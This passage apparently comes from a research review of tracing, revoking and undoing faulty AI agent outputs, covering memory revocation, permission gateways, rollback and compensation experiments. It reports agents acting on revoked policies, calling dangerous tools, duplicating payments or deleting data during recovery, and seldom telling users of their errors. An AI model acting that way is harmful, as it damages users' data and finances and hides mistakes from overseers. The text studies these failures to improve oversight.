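Airlock tends to trace too much, which withdraws good work, rather than too little, which leaves errors in use. This is because it records exposure, so everything an agent received counts unless the agent declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three coding agents, one agent wrote three faulty entries on a shared message board because of an outdated document. The system then marked 11 of the board's 22 entries as tainted, though the outdated text may not have affected some of them. An agent that opened a faulty document to correct it also counted as tainted.

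In the memory experiment, dropping the support check corrected four more answers but lost 1.4% of the harmless memories. Rerunning most steps raised the number of lasting repairs from 94 to 117 but took about four times as many model calls. Rerunning steps can also repeat external actions. When Zhan and colleagues used the rollback feature of LangGraph, another agent framework, to return to a point before the fault, it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 such actions.

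The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with a flagged item. In tests where the fault spread heavily, pausing every tainted agent preserved 54% of the healthy work at risk. A more selective setting, which blocked particular permissions and messages, preserved all of it and let no further tainted effects through. These results favor tracing widely at first and placing holds that staff can lift, then using tests of influence and support to decide which items to withdraw.

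### The case for provenance records

All these methods need records that the agent's software made while the agent was working. Such records are also useful for settling who was responsible. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that harm can come from a combination of tools that each passed a safety review, and that every company involved can then blame another. They propose measuring a party's contribution as:

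contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed)

If the harm had a probability of 0.9 as events unfolded and 0.3 without a supplier's tool, the supplier's contribution would be the difference, 0.6. This applies NeuroTaint's test for implicit influence to a company instead of an input. Nobody can observe the second probability directly, so the paper suggests estimating it from logs, replays and controlled tests. It calls provenance the "only viable basis" for making responsibility computable. The tracing experiments support the narrower claim that an operator who hasn't recorded what each agent read will struggle to reconstruct it later.

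Zhan and colleagues examined the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols, and none could identify the agents that had used a bad output. Ding and colleagues found that summarizing an agent's memories often destroys the links back to their sources. They also note that keeping everything in a log nobody can alter conflicts with a person's right to have their data deleted.

Ding and colleagues' June 2026 survey found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or 6%. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The count shows where researchers have put their effort, at least among the works the survey selected. The search specifically targeted work on rollback and control, so the share in the wider literature may be lower. But the 435 include surveys and benchmarks, which wouldn't be expected to contain a rollback mechanism. The count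 doesn't show what commercial products can do or whether the 27 mechanisms work. The survey is also already partly out of date, since the memory-repair study appeared two months later and reported both success rates and costs.

### Where the log ends

The experiments used far better records than most investigators will have. NeuroTaint reads the full log, including the agent's intermediate reasoning. Airlock covers only what passes through its own software, and the memory-repair method needs an agent built to record its sources. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cataloged 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance. They also found few reports of records protected against tampering.

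Even a complete log can arrive too late to prevent further tainted effects. When Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow with 63 agents, records typically took 27 to 91 seconds to reach the central log, and Airlock prevented all further effects in only one of 22 runs. Investigators could still use those records a week later, though.

Tracing misses more when an effect leaves the company. In the price example, the operator couldn't trace the client's decision because it wasn't in the operator's records. Even if the client had kept a full log, neither company could have searched the other's. A manufacturer's lot number stays on a box when the box is resold, but a quantity that an agent has copied into a new order carries no mark of where it came from. The operator can list the outsiders who received something from the affected set, but has to rely on them to trace it further.

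## Experiments on whether agent systems obey a revocation

Once tracing has given the operator a list of faulty items, the next step is to revoke them. A revocation is only useful if agents stop relying on what it covers. Researchers have tested whether they do, for information in an agent's memory and for permissions such as access tokens. In both cases, a system could record the revocation correctly while agents kept relying on what had been revoked.

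### Revoked policies in agent memory

Many memory systems mark outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, because auditors may need to know what information an agent had on a given date. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents still act on such records, examining five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

Each test paired a revoked policy that allowed something harmful with a current policy that prohibited it. In one scenario, the revoked policy let agents send personal data to outside vendors and the current policy prohibited this. A user asked an ordinary question, the memory system returned the records that best matched it, and the agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the text of the records but not their dates or status, which is how applications usually pass memories to a model.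 Each setup had 810 trials, ten for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

In some tests, the researchers wrote both policies into memory themselves and, where the system allowed it, marked the old one as revoked. In others, they supplied plain text announcing the change and left the system to work out that it revoked the old policy. No system enforced the revocation in every case, and they failed in three ways:

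- *Never recorded.* Given plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies in all nine scenarios without marking the old one.
- *Recorded but invisible.* Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios. But it returns records without their status, so an application can't filter out the revoked ones.
- *Visible but not enforced.* Graphiti shows the status and returns the revoked policy anyway. Mem0 does the same if a developer switches off its filter for expired records, as the researchers did in one setup.

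Shen and colleagues measured the resulting harm in Graphiti and the altered mem0, where they could confirm that the old policy was marked. Both systems returned the old and new policies every time and ranked the revoked one first. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. With mem0's filter on, as it is by default, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials.

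The revoked policy ranked first because these systems sort records by similarity to the question, and the old policies tended to have more absolute wording. The researchers wrote the policies, so the ranking may differ with a real company's records.

The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Better reasoning can't tell an agent which of two contradictory rules is current if nothing it sees indicates that. The rate varied more between scenarios than between models. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where their standing instructions didn't address it, and in 12.9% where the instructions forbade it. However, the two groups involved different actions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a prohibition.

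| Defence | How it works | Unsafe actions (1,620 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent receives whatever the memory returns | 43.1% |
| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Software blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store filter | The memory returns only records without a revocation mark | 0% |
| Store filter and instruction | Both together | 0% |
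| Guard | Software removes revoked or contradicted records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction achieved little because the agent couldn't tell which fact was superseded. One model, Gemma-3-27B, took more unsafe actions with the instruction than without it. The researchers gave the output filter the text of the revoked policies, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

### Checking validity when the agent reads

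Shen and colleagues designed the guard to work with any memory system. It intercepts each search and first removes records marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other on the same subject and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred age from the order of the search results. With one memory system, this led it to withhold the current policy and keep the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

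The guard's score of zero in the table is unsurprising, because it read the same marks as the store filter. The tests in which the system had to detect the revocation from plain text are more informative. With mem0, the guard prevented every unsafe action, while the store filter let through 5 of 810 in one setup and 24 in the other. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315, partly because Zep splits a policy into several records and revokes only some of them. With cognee and Graphiti, slightly more unsafe actions occurred with the guard than with no defence. Across all the plain-text tests, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

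*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found the same weakness in Graphiti using facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83.3%. Murshed also tested a simpler remedy, showing the model when each fact applied. In a setup that retained every version of each fact, one model answered 32.7% of questions correctly without dates and 98.3% with them.

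Dates help when the newest record is correct, but after a fault it may not be. Suppose an agent overwrites a correct price with a wrong one, and the operator revokes the wrong price so that the old one applies again. The revoked price is the newer record, so a model that relies on dates would select it, as would the second stage of the guard. Murshed's benchmark leaves out corrections that mark an earlier statement as wrong.

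Provenance doesn't solve this problem either, because a revoked policy can have a genuine source. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits short memories with accurate links to their source records, but newer records have replaced some of those sources. The agent has a limited number of checks and sees a correction only if it uses one on the affected memory. Finding the correction may not be enough. *TRACE* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the memory system LightMem failed to adapt in 78.6% of cases where it had already retrieved the updated information.

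### Decisions based on a revoked record

A filter removes the revoked record but not the conclusions agents have already drawn from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by storing a note of the decision whenever an agent chose the unsafe action. They then gave related tasks to three more agents in turn, with the store filter on. When the researchers had written the note directly into memory, these agents took the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs. The filter had reduced the rate to zero in the main experiment, but it did not remove the note because Graphiti still listed it as current.

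The effect was much weaker when the note went through Graphiti's normal intake, which discarded most notes or marked them as superseded. Only 22 of 358 notes remained current, and the rates were between 7.5% and 12.8%. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions as memories would be closer to the first case. Its operator would have to revoke the whole affected set, including those decisions, not just the original policy.

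Review by a second agent provided little protection. The reviewer didn't see the first agent's proposal and searched the same memory with its own question. It also chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 runs where the first agent had chosen it. When the filter applied to every agent's searches, no agent chose the unsafe action.

The researchers also gave agents decoy tools that recorded each attempt without carrying it out. Agents called a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs, and in 2.2% when either the filter or the guard was on. A safeguard that refused dangerous shell commands left the rate at 17.2%, because most of the calls didn't match its definition of dangerous.

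### From the issuer's record to the prevented effect

Permissions add a further difficulty, because copies of them sit in many places. A *gateway* is software that checks an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Gateways often keep a copy of the permission so that they don't have to ask the issuer each time, and a revocation has to reach every copy. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

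- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
- C1: The sender queues a notice.
- C2: The receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- C3: That server verifies the notice and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway blocks the permission and confirms that it has done so.
- C5: No forbidden effect occurs through any of the gateways during a stated period.

The paper calls a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. A short proof shows why records up to C3 are not enough. Suppose two runs have identical records up to that stage. In the first, every gateway blocks the permission and refuses the agent's calls. In the second, one gateway never gets the update and lets a call through. Anyone who sees only those records must give both runs the same verdict, so they can't confirm the first revocation as complete without wrongly confirming the second. To tell the runs apart, an operator needs evidence from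 the gateways and the tools, or a guarantee that gateways hard-fail when they receive no messages.

Liu and colleagues produced the second situation on 16 cloud machines. Two servers received revocations and passed them on to four gateways each. A firewall rule then cut one server off from its gateways but left everything else working. Both servers still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and again in 30 more on a separate set of machines. After the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways refused every call.

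The design determined the share of 112 in 225, because the researchers assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways they cut off. The experiment shows the effect one broken link can have, but it doesn't measure how often links break.

They also revoked permission while a live agent was working. Once the gateways had applied the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls, and none had any effect. When the notice had got only as far as C3, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and completed its task in only four of 60 runs, so the experiment is little evidence of how a more competent agent would behave, and such an agent might do more in the same time.

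Confirmation from the gateways doesn't prove that a revocation is complete either. In eight constructed cases, only one of which was complete, a rule that accepted C4 as completion wrongly marked five of the others as complete. In three of those five, a forbidden call or effect had already gone through. Liu and colleagues' monitor, which also waits for the stated period to end and checks for effects, classified all eight cases correctly. If it finds a forbidden effect, a late confirmation doesn't change that finding.

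### Delegated authority and work that finishes late

An agent can pass part of its authority to other agents, which may keep working after the first has stopped. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that queued work can outlast its approval. Revoking the first agent's token may therefore not stop the other agents or the queued work.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a worker agent that serves two clients. Under the first client's authority, it has made a reservation and placed a message in a queue. The controlling software then cancels the task, revokes the client's token and detects that the local program has exited. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue and can turn the reservation into a purchase. Deleting the worker would be wrong because it also has valid work for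 the second client. *VERA* (2026) addresses a similar problem by revoking a single link in a delegation chain while preserving any authority that has another valid route.

Zhu and Wang's solution has two main parts. A *cut* retires the original authority, so nobody can use it to create new permissions. A *fence* makes the service that would carry out the purchase refuse anything that relies on the retired authority. Shared work can continue only if it switches explicitly to another client's current authority. They compared these measures using a job that was already scheduled when the shutdown began:

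| Measure | Result for the late job |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Took effect in both cases |
| Cancellation and cut | Took effect in the one case tested |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | Refused in both cases |

The fence also held after a restart and against a program still working from outdated information. All 17 test cases, including these, gave the expected result. However, they ran on a local system with harmless records in place of real purchases, so they test the method's logic and not the behavior of actual banks or cloud services.

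At the end of a shutdown, the method gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means the retired authority can cause no further effects at the registered services. *Not-Quiescent* means some route is still open. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing, for example because an outside service can't show whether it has installed the fence. A missing answer never counts as success, however long the wait. After an Indeterminate verdict, operators should assume that the exposure window may still be open and keep watching for late effects. A Quiescent verdict doesn't mean that earlier effects have been reversed, because Zhu and Wang leave reversal to a separate process.

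### Refusing when the information is too old

A gateway that checked with the issuer before every action could catch each revocation immediately, but it would be slow and depend on a constant connection. A compromise is *bounded staleness*, a form of hard-fail with a grace period. The gateway relies on its last update for a limited time, then stops acting until it gets a new one.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built a gate of this kind for agents that change cloud systems. It works as follows:

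1. The agent holds no credentials of its own and asks the gate to carry out an approved change.
2. The gate compares the number stamped on the approval with a central counter, which goes up whenever someone issues a revocation. If the numbers differ, it refuses.
3. It fetches the current value of the counter every 5 seconds and discards its copy after 5 seconds.
4. If it can't get a new value, it refuses every request.

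The gate stopped accepting old approvals an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and within 5.2 seconds in every case. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations arrive at random moments. In 1,000 simulated cases where the gate lost its connection to the counter, it refused every request once its copy had expired.

The 5.2 seconds apply only to new requests. When the gate accepts a request, it issues a temporary credential for the requested change, which lasts 60 seconds on one platform and 900 on the other. A credential issued just before the revocation could therefore remain valid for 15 minutes, although He and Yu limit what it can be used for.

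The number of actions that slip through also depends on the agent's speed. *VERA* suggests a budget for them:

actions on outdated authority = rate × (lifetime of the permission + delay in spreading the news)

If the lifetime is 5 seconds and the delay is 0.2 seconds, an agent that makes one payment a minute would usually make none in those 5.2 seconds, but an agent that edits 20 records a second could make 104 edits. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the number of actions instead of the time. If a gateway had to check again after every ten actions, an agent could take at most ten after a revocation, whatever its speed. The limit applies to each copy of the permission, so five agents with a copy each could take 50 actions in total.

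Refusing to act reduces availability. An outage of He and Yu's gate blocks every agent that depends on it. Revocation is also imprecise in their design, because raising the central counter cancels all the approvals that agents haven't yet used. Liu and colleagues simulated a stricter policy with 1,000 gateways and a fault that blocked 20% of the revocation paths. Checking before every action and refusing when no answer came cut availability for legitimate work by 20 percentage points and took 600 messages per gateway.

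Other methods in the simulation avoided that loss but let some revoked calls through. Checking a shared log every 10 seconds allowed about 51 such calls per gateway and took six messages. Sending notices directly, with a second route for repairs, allowed fewer than one and took eight messages, but it exceeded the researchers' message limit when the fault blocked half of the paths. A few late calls may be acceptable for an agent that drafts internal notes, but a temporary stoppage would probably do less harm for one that makes irreversible payments.

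### Relying parties outside the operator's systems

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the memory or the gateways. A company can often control these for its own agents, but not for a supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In the simplest, which corresponds to the experiments above, one organization governs every agent. In a federated setting, several organizations share a set of rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority.

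This limit shows in the methods, since Liu and colleagues' monitor covers only the gateways on its list and Zhu and Wang's verdict covers only registered services. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gate that, like He and Yu's, refuses to act once its revocation data passes a set age. The design has no published measurements yet, and it leaves open how a revocation should spread between organizations.

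Suppose a purchasing agent loses its authority at noon, and the operator's gate refuses new orders five seconds later. A supplier who received an order at 11:50 has no such gate and may already be packing the goods. Even if the operator published a list of revoked orders, the supplier's software might not check it, or might treat the order as valid when the list was unavailable, as web browsers often do with certificates. The supplier may also have a legal claim to payment if the agent still appeared to have authority. None of the experiments included an outside business or a person who had read an agent's message, so they don't show how many such parties would stop in time.

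## Experiments on undoing agents' actions

Revoking a faulty item stops agents from relying on it but doesn't undo the edits, bookings and payments they have already made. Some tools built to undo such actions restore a saved copy of the agent's files, while others make a compensating call for each action, such as cancelling a booking. In most tests of these tools, the repair starts as soon as something goes wrong, while the agent is still working.

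### Restoring a snapshot

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a tool that saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. A checkpoint holds both the agent's context and the contents of its working folder. When an agent gets stuck, it can go back:

1. The agent reads a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each, and picks one.
2. It writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
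3. The software restores the folder and the context to that checkpoint.
4. The software adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a checking program reported the first unmet requirement. Agents using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without the tool and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly at the same point. Agents that continued from that point finished 8% of the runs, while agents that could rewind finished 30%.

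One assignment shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files without changing six deliberately damaged test files, but it overwrote them by running a script with the wrong setting. Without the tool, the agent created new damaged files that didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs. With the tool, the agent returned to the moment just before it ran the script, which restored the originals and kept the repairs.

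Success fell to 65.9% when the tool restored only the folder from a checkpoint, and to 43.9% when it restored only the context. Agents that never rewound did much better than the context-only group, at 62.2%, probably because restoring only the context made the agent forget changes that were still in the folder. An operator who rolled back an agent's memory after it had paid an invoice would create the same mismatch, and the agent might pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a tool, ACRFence, that guards against this by recording irreversible effects, which limits what a restored agent can retry.

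AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, including network requests and calls to other companies' services. It therefore suits an agent that writes code but is of little use for one that sends payments.

### Later work that a snapshot erases

A snapshot can also restore too much. In their file tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then, in some cases, a second writer change it too. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

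| After the agent's edit | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

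A *three-way merge* compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the file as it is now. It removes the agent's changes and keeps later ones, unless the two overlap. Each method gave the same result on all four versions of the file. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but keeps the agent's mistake.

The same problem appeared in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. An agent saved a change, a colleague saved another, and the researchers ran a command that undoes the latest change. The command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's. In a small database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row a colleague had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for that state would have passed. This is a serious weakness when an operator discovers a flaw late, because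 more people will have added work in the meantime.

### Labelling tools by how well their effects can be undone

An operator who knew in advance which actions were hard to undo could require approval for them. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for how hard an action is to undo, and have applied them to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol.

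| Class | Meaning | Share of tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 62.1% | Act freely |
| R1 | Exact restoration possible | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensation possible at a known, limited cost | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 21.5% | Never act alone |

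Of the 203 tools that have some effect, 115 (57%) are in R4. This is a count of available tools, so it doesn't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample with help from an AI system and rated 148 tools. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi put two tools in R1, although the sample included all 31 that the registry places there. The two sets of labels differ partly because they reflect different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. The 51% match does not measure the registry's accuracy, because the sample overrepresented the rarer classes and most of Sufi's ratings were AI suggestions approved in batches.

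Some tools have no single correct label. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored a draft in a rich-text editor. An operator would need to know the browser and the type of editor before deciding whether an agent may close a tab.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use reversibility to block actions before they happen. A person first writes rules listing how to reverse each tool's effects. For an action that an agent can only compensate, the score is:

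score = confidence in the rule × (1 − loss)

The loss is a number between 0 and 1 for what the compensation can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. If a reversal takes several steps, the software uses the lowest score. It blocks any action that scores below 0.8. A booking with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so the agent can't make it. Since confidence never exceeds 1, the software blocks every action with a loss above 0.2.

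Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but stronger models often did worse with the gate. One model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The results show that refusing hard-to-reverse actions can stop an agent from doing much of its job, but the score measures completed tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented.

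### Compensation planned by a model or driven by a log

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the saga, in which each step has a compensation, to language models. The system starts with a plan the user has approved, such as a trip with flights, hotels and a train. A language model designs the workflow and creates two agents for each step, one to carry it out and one to compensate for it. A separate agent checks the results. If a check fails, the system works out which steps are affected, runs their compensations in reverse order and makes a new plan.

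Chang and Geng chose four planning problems for their tests. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Without their system, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline. This result supports having a separate checker, but it is weaker evidence about reversing real effects, because the benchmark provides descriptions of problems without any tools for booking or cancelling.

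Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take most of the recovery away from the model. Their software records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, it does the following:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative and tries it.
3. If that also fails, it works backward through the log and runs a compensating call for each completed action.
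4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent knows what it has undone.

Developers can specify the compensating calls. Otherwise a language model looks for them, as it did in most of the tests. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems their software was 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM, or more, in both time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The results varied widely between tasks:

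| Task | Successful runs, SagaLLM / RAC | Tokens, SagaLLM / RAC | Seconds, SagaLLM / RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a late flight | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 52,000 / 9,000 | 106 / 14 |
| Machines that break down temporarily | 1 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 71,000 / 9,000 | 532 / 18 |
| Machines that break down for good | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 80,000 / 76,000 | 202 / 58 |
| Group booking whose third flight fails | 1 of 3 / 2 of 3 | 95,000 / 189,000 | 173 / 74 |
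| Telecom customer service | 100% / 99% | 100,000 / 176,000 | 32 / 58 |

The group booking test is the closest to a retraction, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC succeeded more often than SagaLLM there but used twice as many tokens. In the telecom tests, handing the customer to a person counted as a success. SagaLLM did this in most cases and fully completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%, so RAC's extra tokens led to more finished work.

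The comparison has two weaknesses. Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run, so they tested their own modified version. They also ran each planning problem only three times.

Two of the software's rules would cause problems in a real retraction. If it finds no compensating call for an action, it treats the action as having had no effect worth undoing. This makes sense for printing text on a screen, but the software would treat an email that nobody can unsend the same way. It also rolls back everything in the log, including correct work.

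### Recoveries that add harm

Trying to repair an action can also make things worse. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies lost acknowledgements, in which an outside service carries out an action but its reply never arrives. The agent sees only an error, and if it tries again, it may duplicate the action.

They ran 12 workflows with two small open models, once normally and once with a lost reply. To separate poor recovery from general incompetence, they counted only the runs in which the agent could do the task without the fault:

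recovery rate = successes despite the fault / successes without it = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.7%

This is also the exactly-once rate, because a run counted as a success only if every required effect happened and none happened twice. The benchmark tracks duplicate and missing effects separately. When agents simply retried, they produced duplicates in 53.3% of 960 runs. Newer models were no safer, with Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicating an effect in 65.6% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 51.3%.

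The timing of the fault made a large difference. The following recovery rates are for those two newer models, on four workflows where the researchers could interrupt an action at three points:

| Method | Before the action takes effect | Partway through | After it takes effect, with the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an identifier for each call | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
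| Keep a local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check what happened, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Identifiers can prevent duplicates only if the outside service recognizes them, and just three of the 12 workflows used services that did. When Sah and colleagues added identifier recognition to all 12, the recovery rate after a lost reply rose from 33.2% to 97.2% and duplicates disappeared. They left snapshots and sagas out of the full comparison because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service and because the tools came with no registered compensations.

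Faults that arise naturally also lead to harmful repairs. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, payment and other apps where agents write short programs. A program for a purchase might fill the cart and save a delivery address before ordering. If the order fails, the agent sees an error and runs a revised version of the whole program, which can repeat the two steps that already worked.

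The two researchers sampled 200 such failures and confirmed from the database that 145 had been partly carried out. In 143 of these they could tell whether the recovery did harm, and in 30 it did. Twenty of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, four deleted a user's existing data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30 cases, the harm remained at the end of the run.

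That is 21% of the sample, but the weighted estimate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. The weighted figure is higher because models from before 2025 did harm more often (18 of 61 cases) than later models (12 of 82) and account for 1,403 of the 1,917 failures in the full collection. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping, and some of the six new mistakes might have happened without any failure. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to similar agents and can't be applied directly to bank payments.

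Trofimov and Novikov also tested whether identifiers would help. In a pilot with 17 cases, the model gave repeated actions new identifiers, so the software didn't recognize them as repeats. Six recoveries were harmful when identifiers weren't enforced, five when they were, and seven when the software rejected every call without one.

An identifier could instead be derived from the content of the call, so that identical calls share one. This would have matched all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched legitimate actions in 30 cases, such as when an agent emptied a cart and needed to add the same item again. Sah and colleagues also derived their identifiers from call content, assuming that identical calls within a task represented a single intended action. Their 97.2% figure may therefore not hold for tasks in which an agent legitimately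 repeats an action.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

A lost reply or a crashed program signals that something is wrong, but an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line receives a message confirming success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in earlier tests, restored the situation just after each one, and let 12 models continue from there with different amounts of help.

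| Help given | Error corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Error corrected, best model | Complete recovery, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

To recover completely, an agent had to correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In customer-service tasks, it also had to meet the user's goal, follow company policy and tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, ran on only 75 of the 129 cases. Some errors could not be fixed, which lowers all the rates. In cases the researchers had fixed themselves, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan.

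Telling most models only that an error had occurred barely helped them fix it. An operator who has traced the fault would do better to give the agent the repair steps, although most attempts failed even with them. Finishing a task is also poor evidence that an agent has fixed its mistake. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

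Most agents rarely reported their mistakes either. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. In one set of tasks, 84 runs corrected the error with the help of a plan, but 13 of them later undid the correction.

### What people prefer in a recovery

An agent can often repair a mistake in more than one way, and the people affected may care which one it chooses. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans. People tended to choose fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. In scenarios about mental health support, they gave more weight to clear communication and the user's choice.

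These average preferences are weak. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scenarios also described the harm in advance, which gave raters little reason to value a search for further damage. An operator who doesn't know how many payments were wrong might reasonably want a slower, more thorough repair.

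Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access, posts the file in the correct channel and explains the error.

The researchers trained a small model on the comparisons and used it to choose among ten plans written by a language model. People preferred the resulting recoveries to those of an unaided agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 67% of the time. BackBench therefore measures people's preferences between recoveries, which may not match how much harm the agent removed.

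### Whether the agent or a fixed program should do the undoing

Perera and colleagues argue that recovery shouldn't depend on a language model's reasoning. In one run they describe, SagaLLM had no token limit and replanned ten times, using 5 million tokens before giving up. They also found that ordinary agents without recovery software failed every run of their three added problems when the prompt didn't explain how to recover. Adding that explanation helped with only one of the three. The harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov reported are consistent with this argument, since in each case the agent itself decided how to continue after a failure.

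The argument for letting the agent decide how to undo its actions is that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation. Chang and Geng use a model to write compensations so that developers don't have to program them for each new workflow. In AgentRewind, the agent chose a checkpoint that saved finished work a restart from the beginning would have lost. Fixed programs can also make mistakes. RAC undoes correct actions along with faulty ones, and identifiers based on content would block repeats that a task requires. Testing with stronger reasoning didn't show which approach was better. When Perera and colleagues repeated the group booking with GPT-5.4, all the systems, including their own, failed all three runs.

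The designs overlap. RAC asks a model to find alternatives and, where necessary, compensations, while AgentRewind uses ordinary software to do the restoring. The experiments give good reason to use fixed software to keep the log, recognize repeated calls and carry out the reversal. Deciding which actions to reverse takes more judgment, particularly when later work overlaps with the fault. Unaided agents performed too poorly to be trusted with that decision, so a person should approve the list of reversals for payments and other costly actions.

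### Faults found at once and flaws found late

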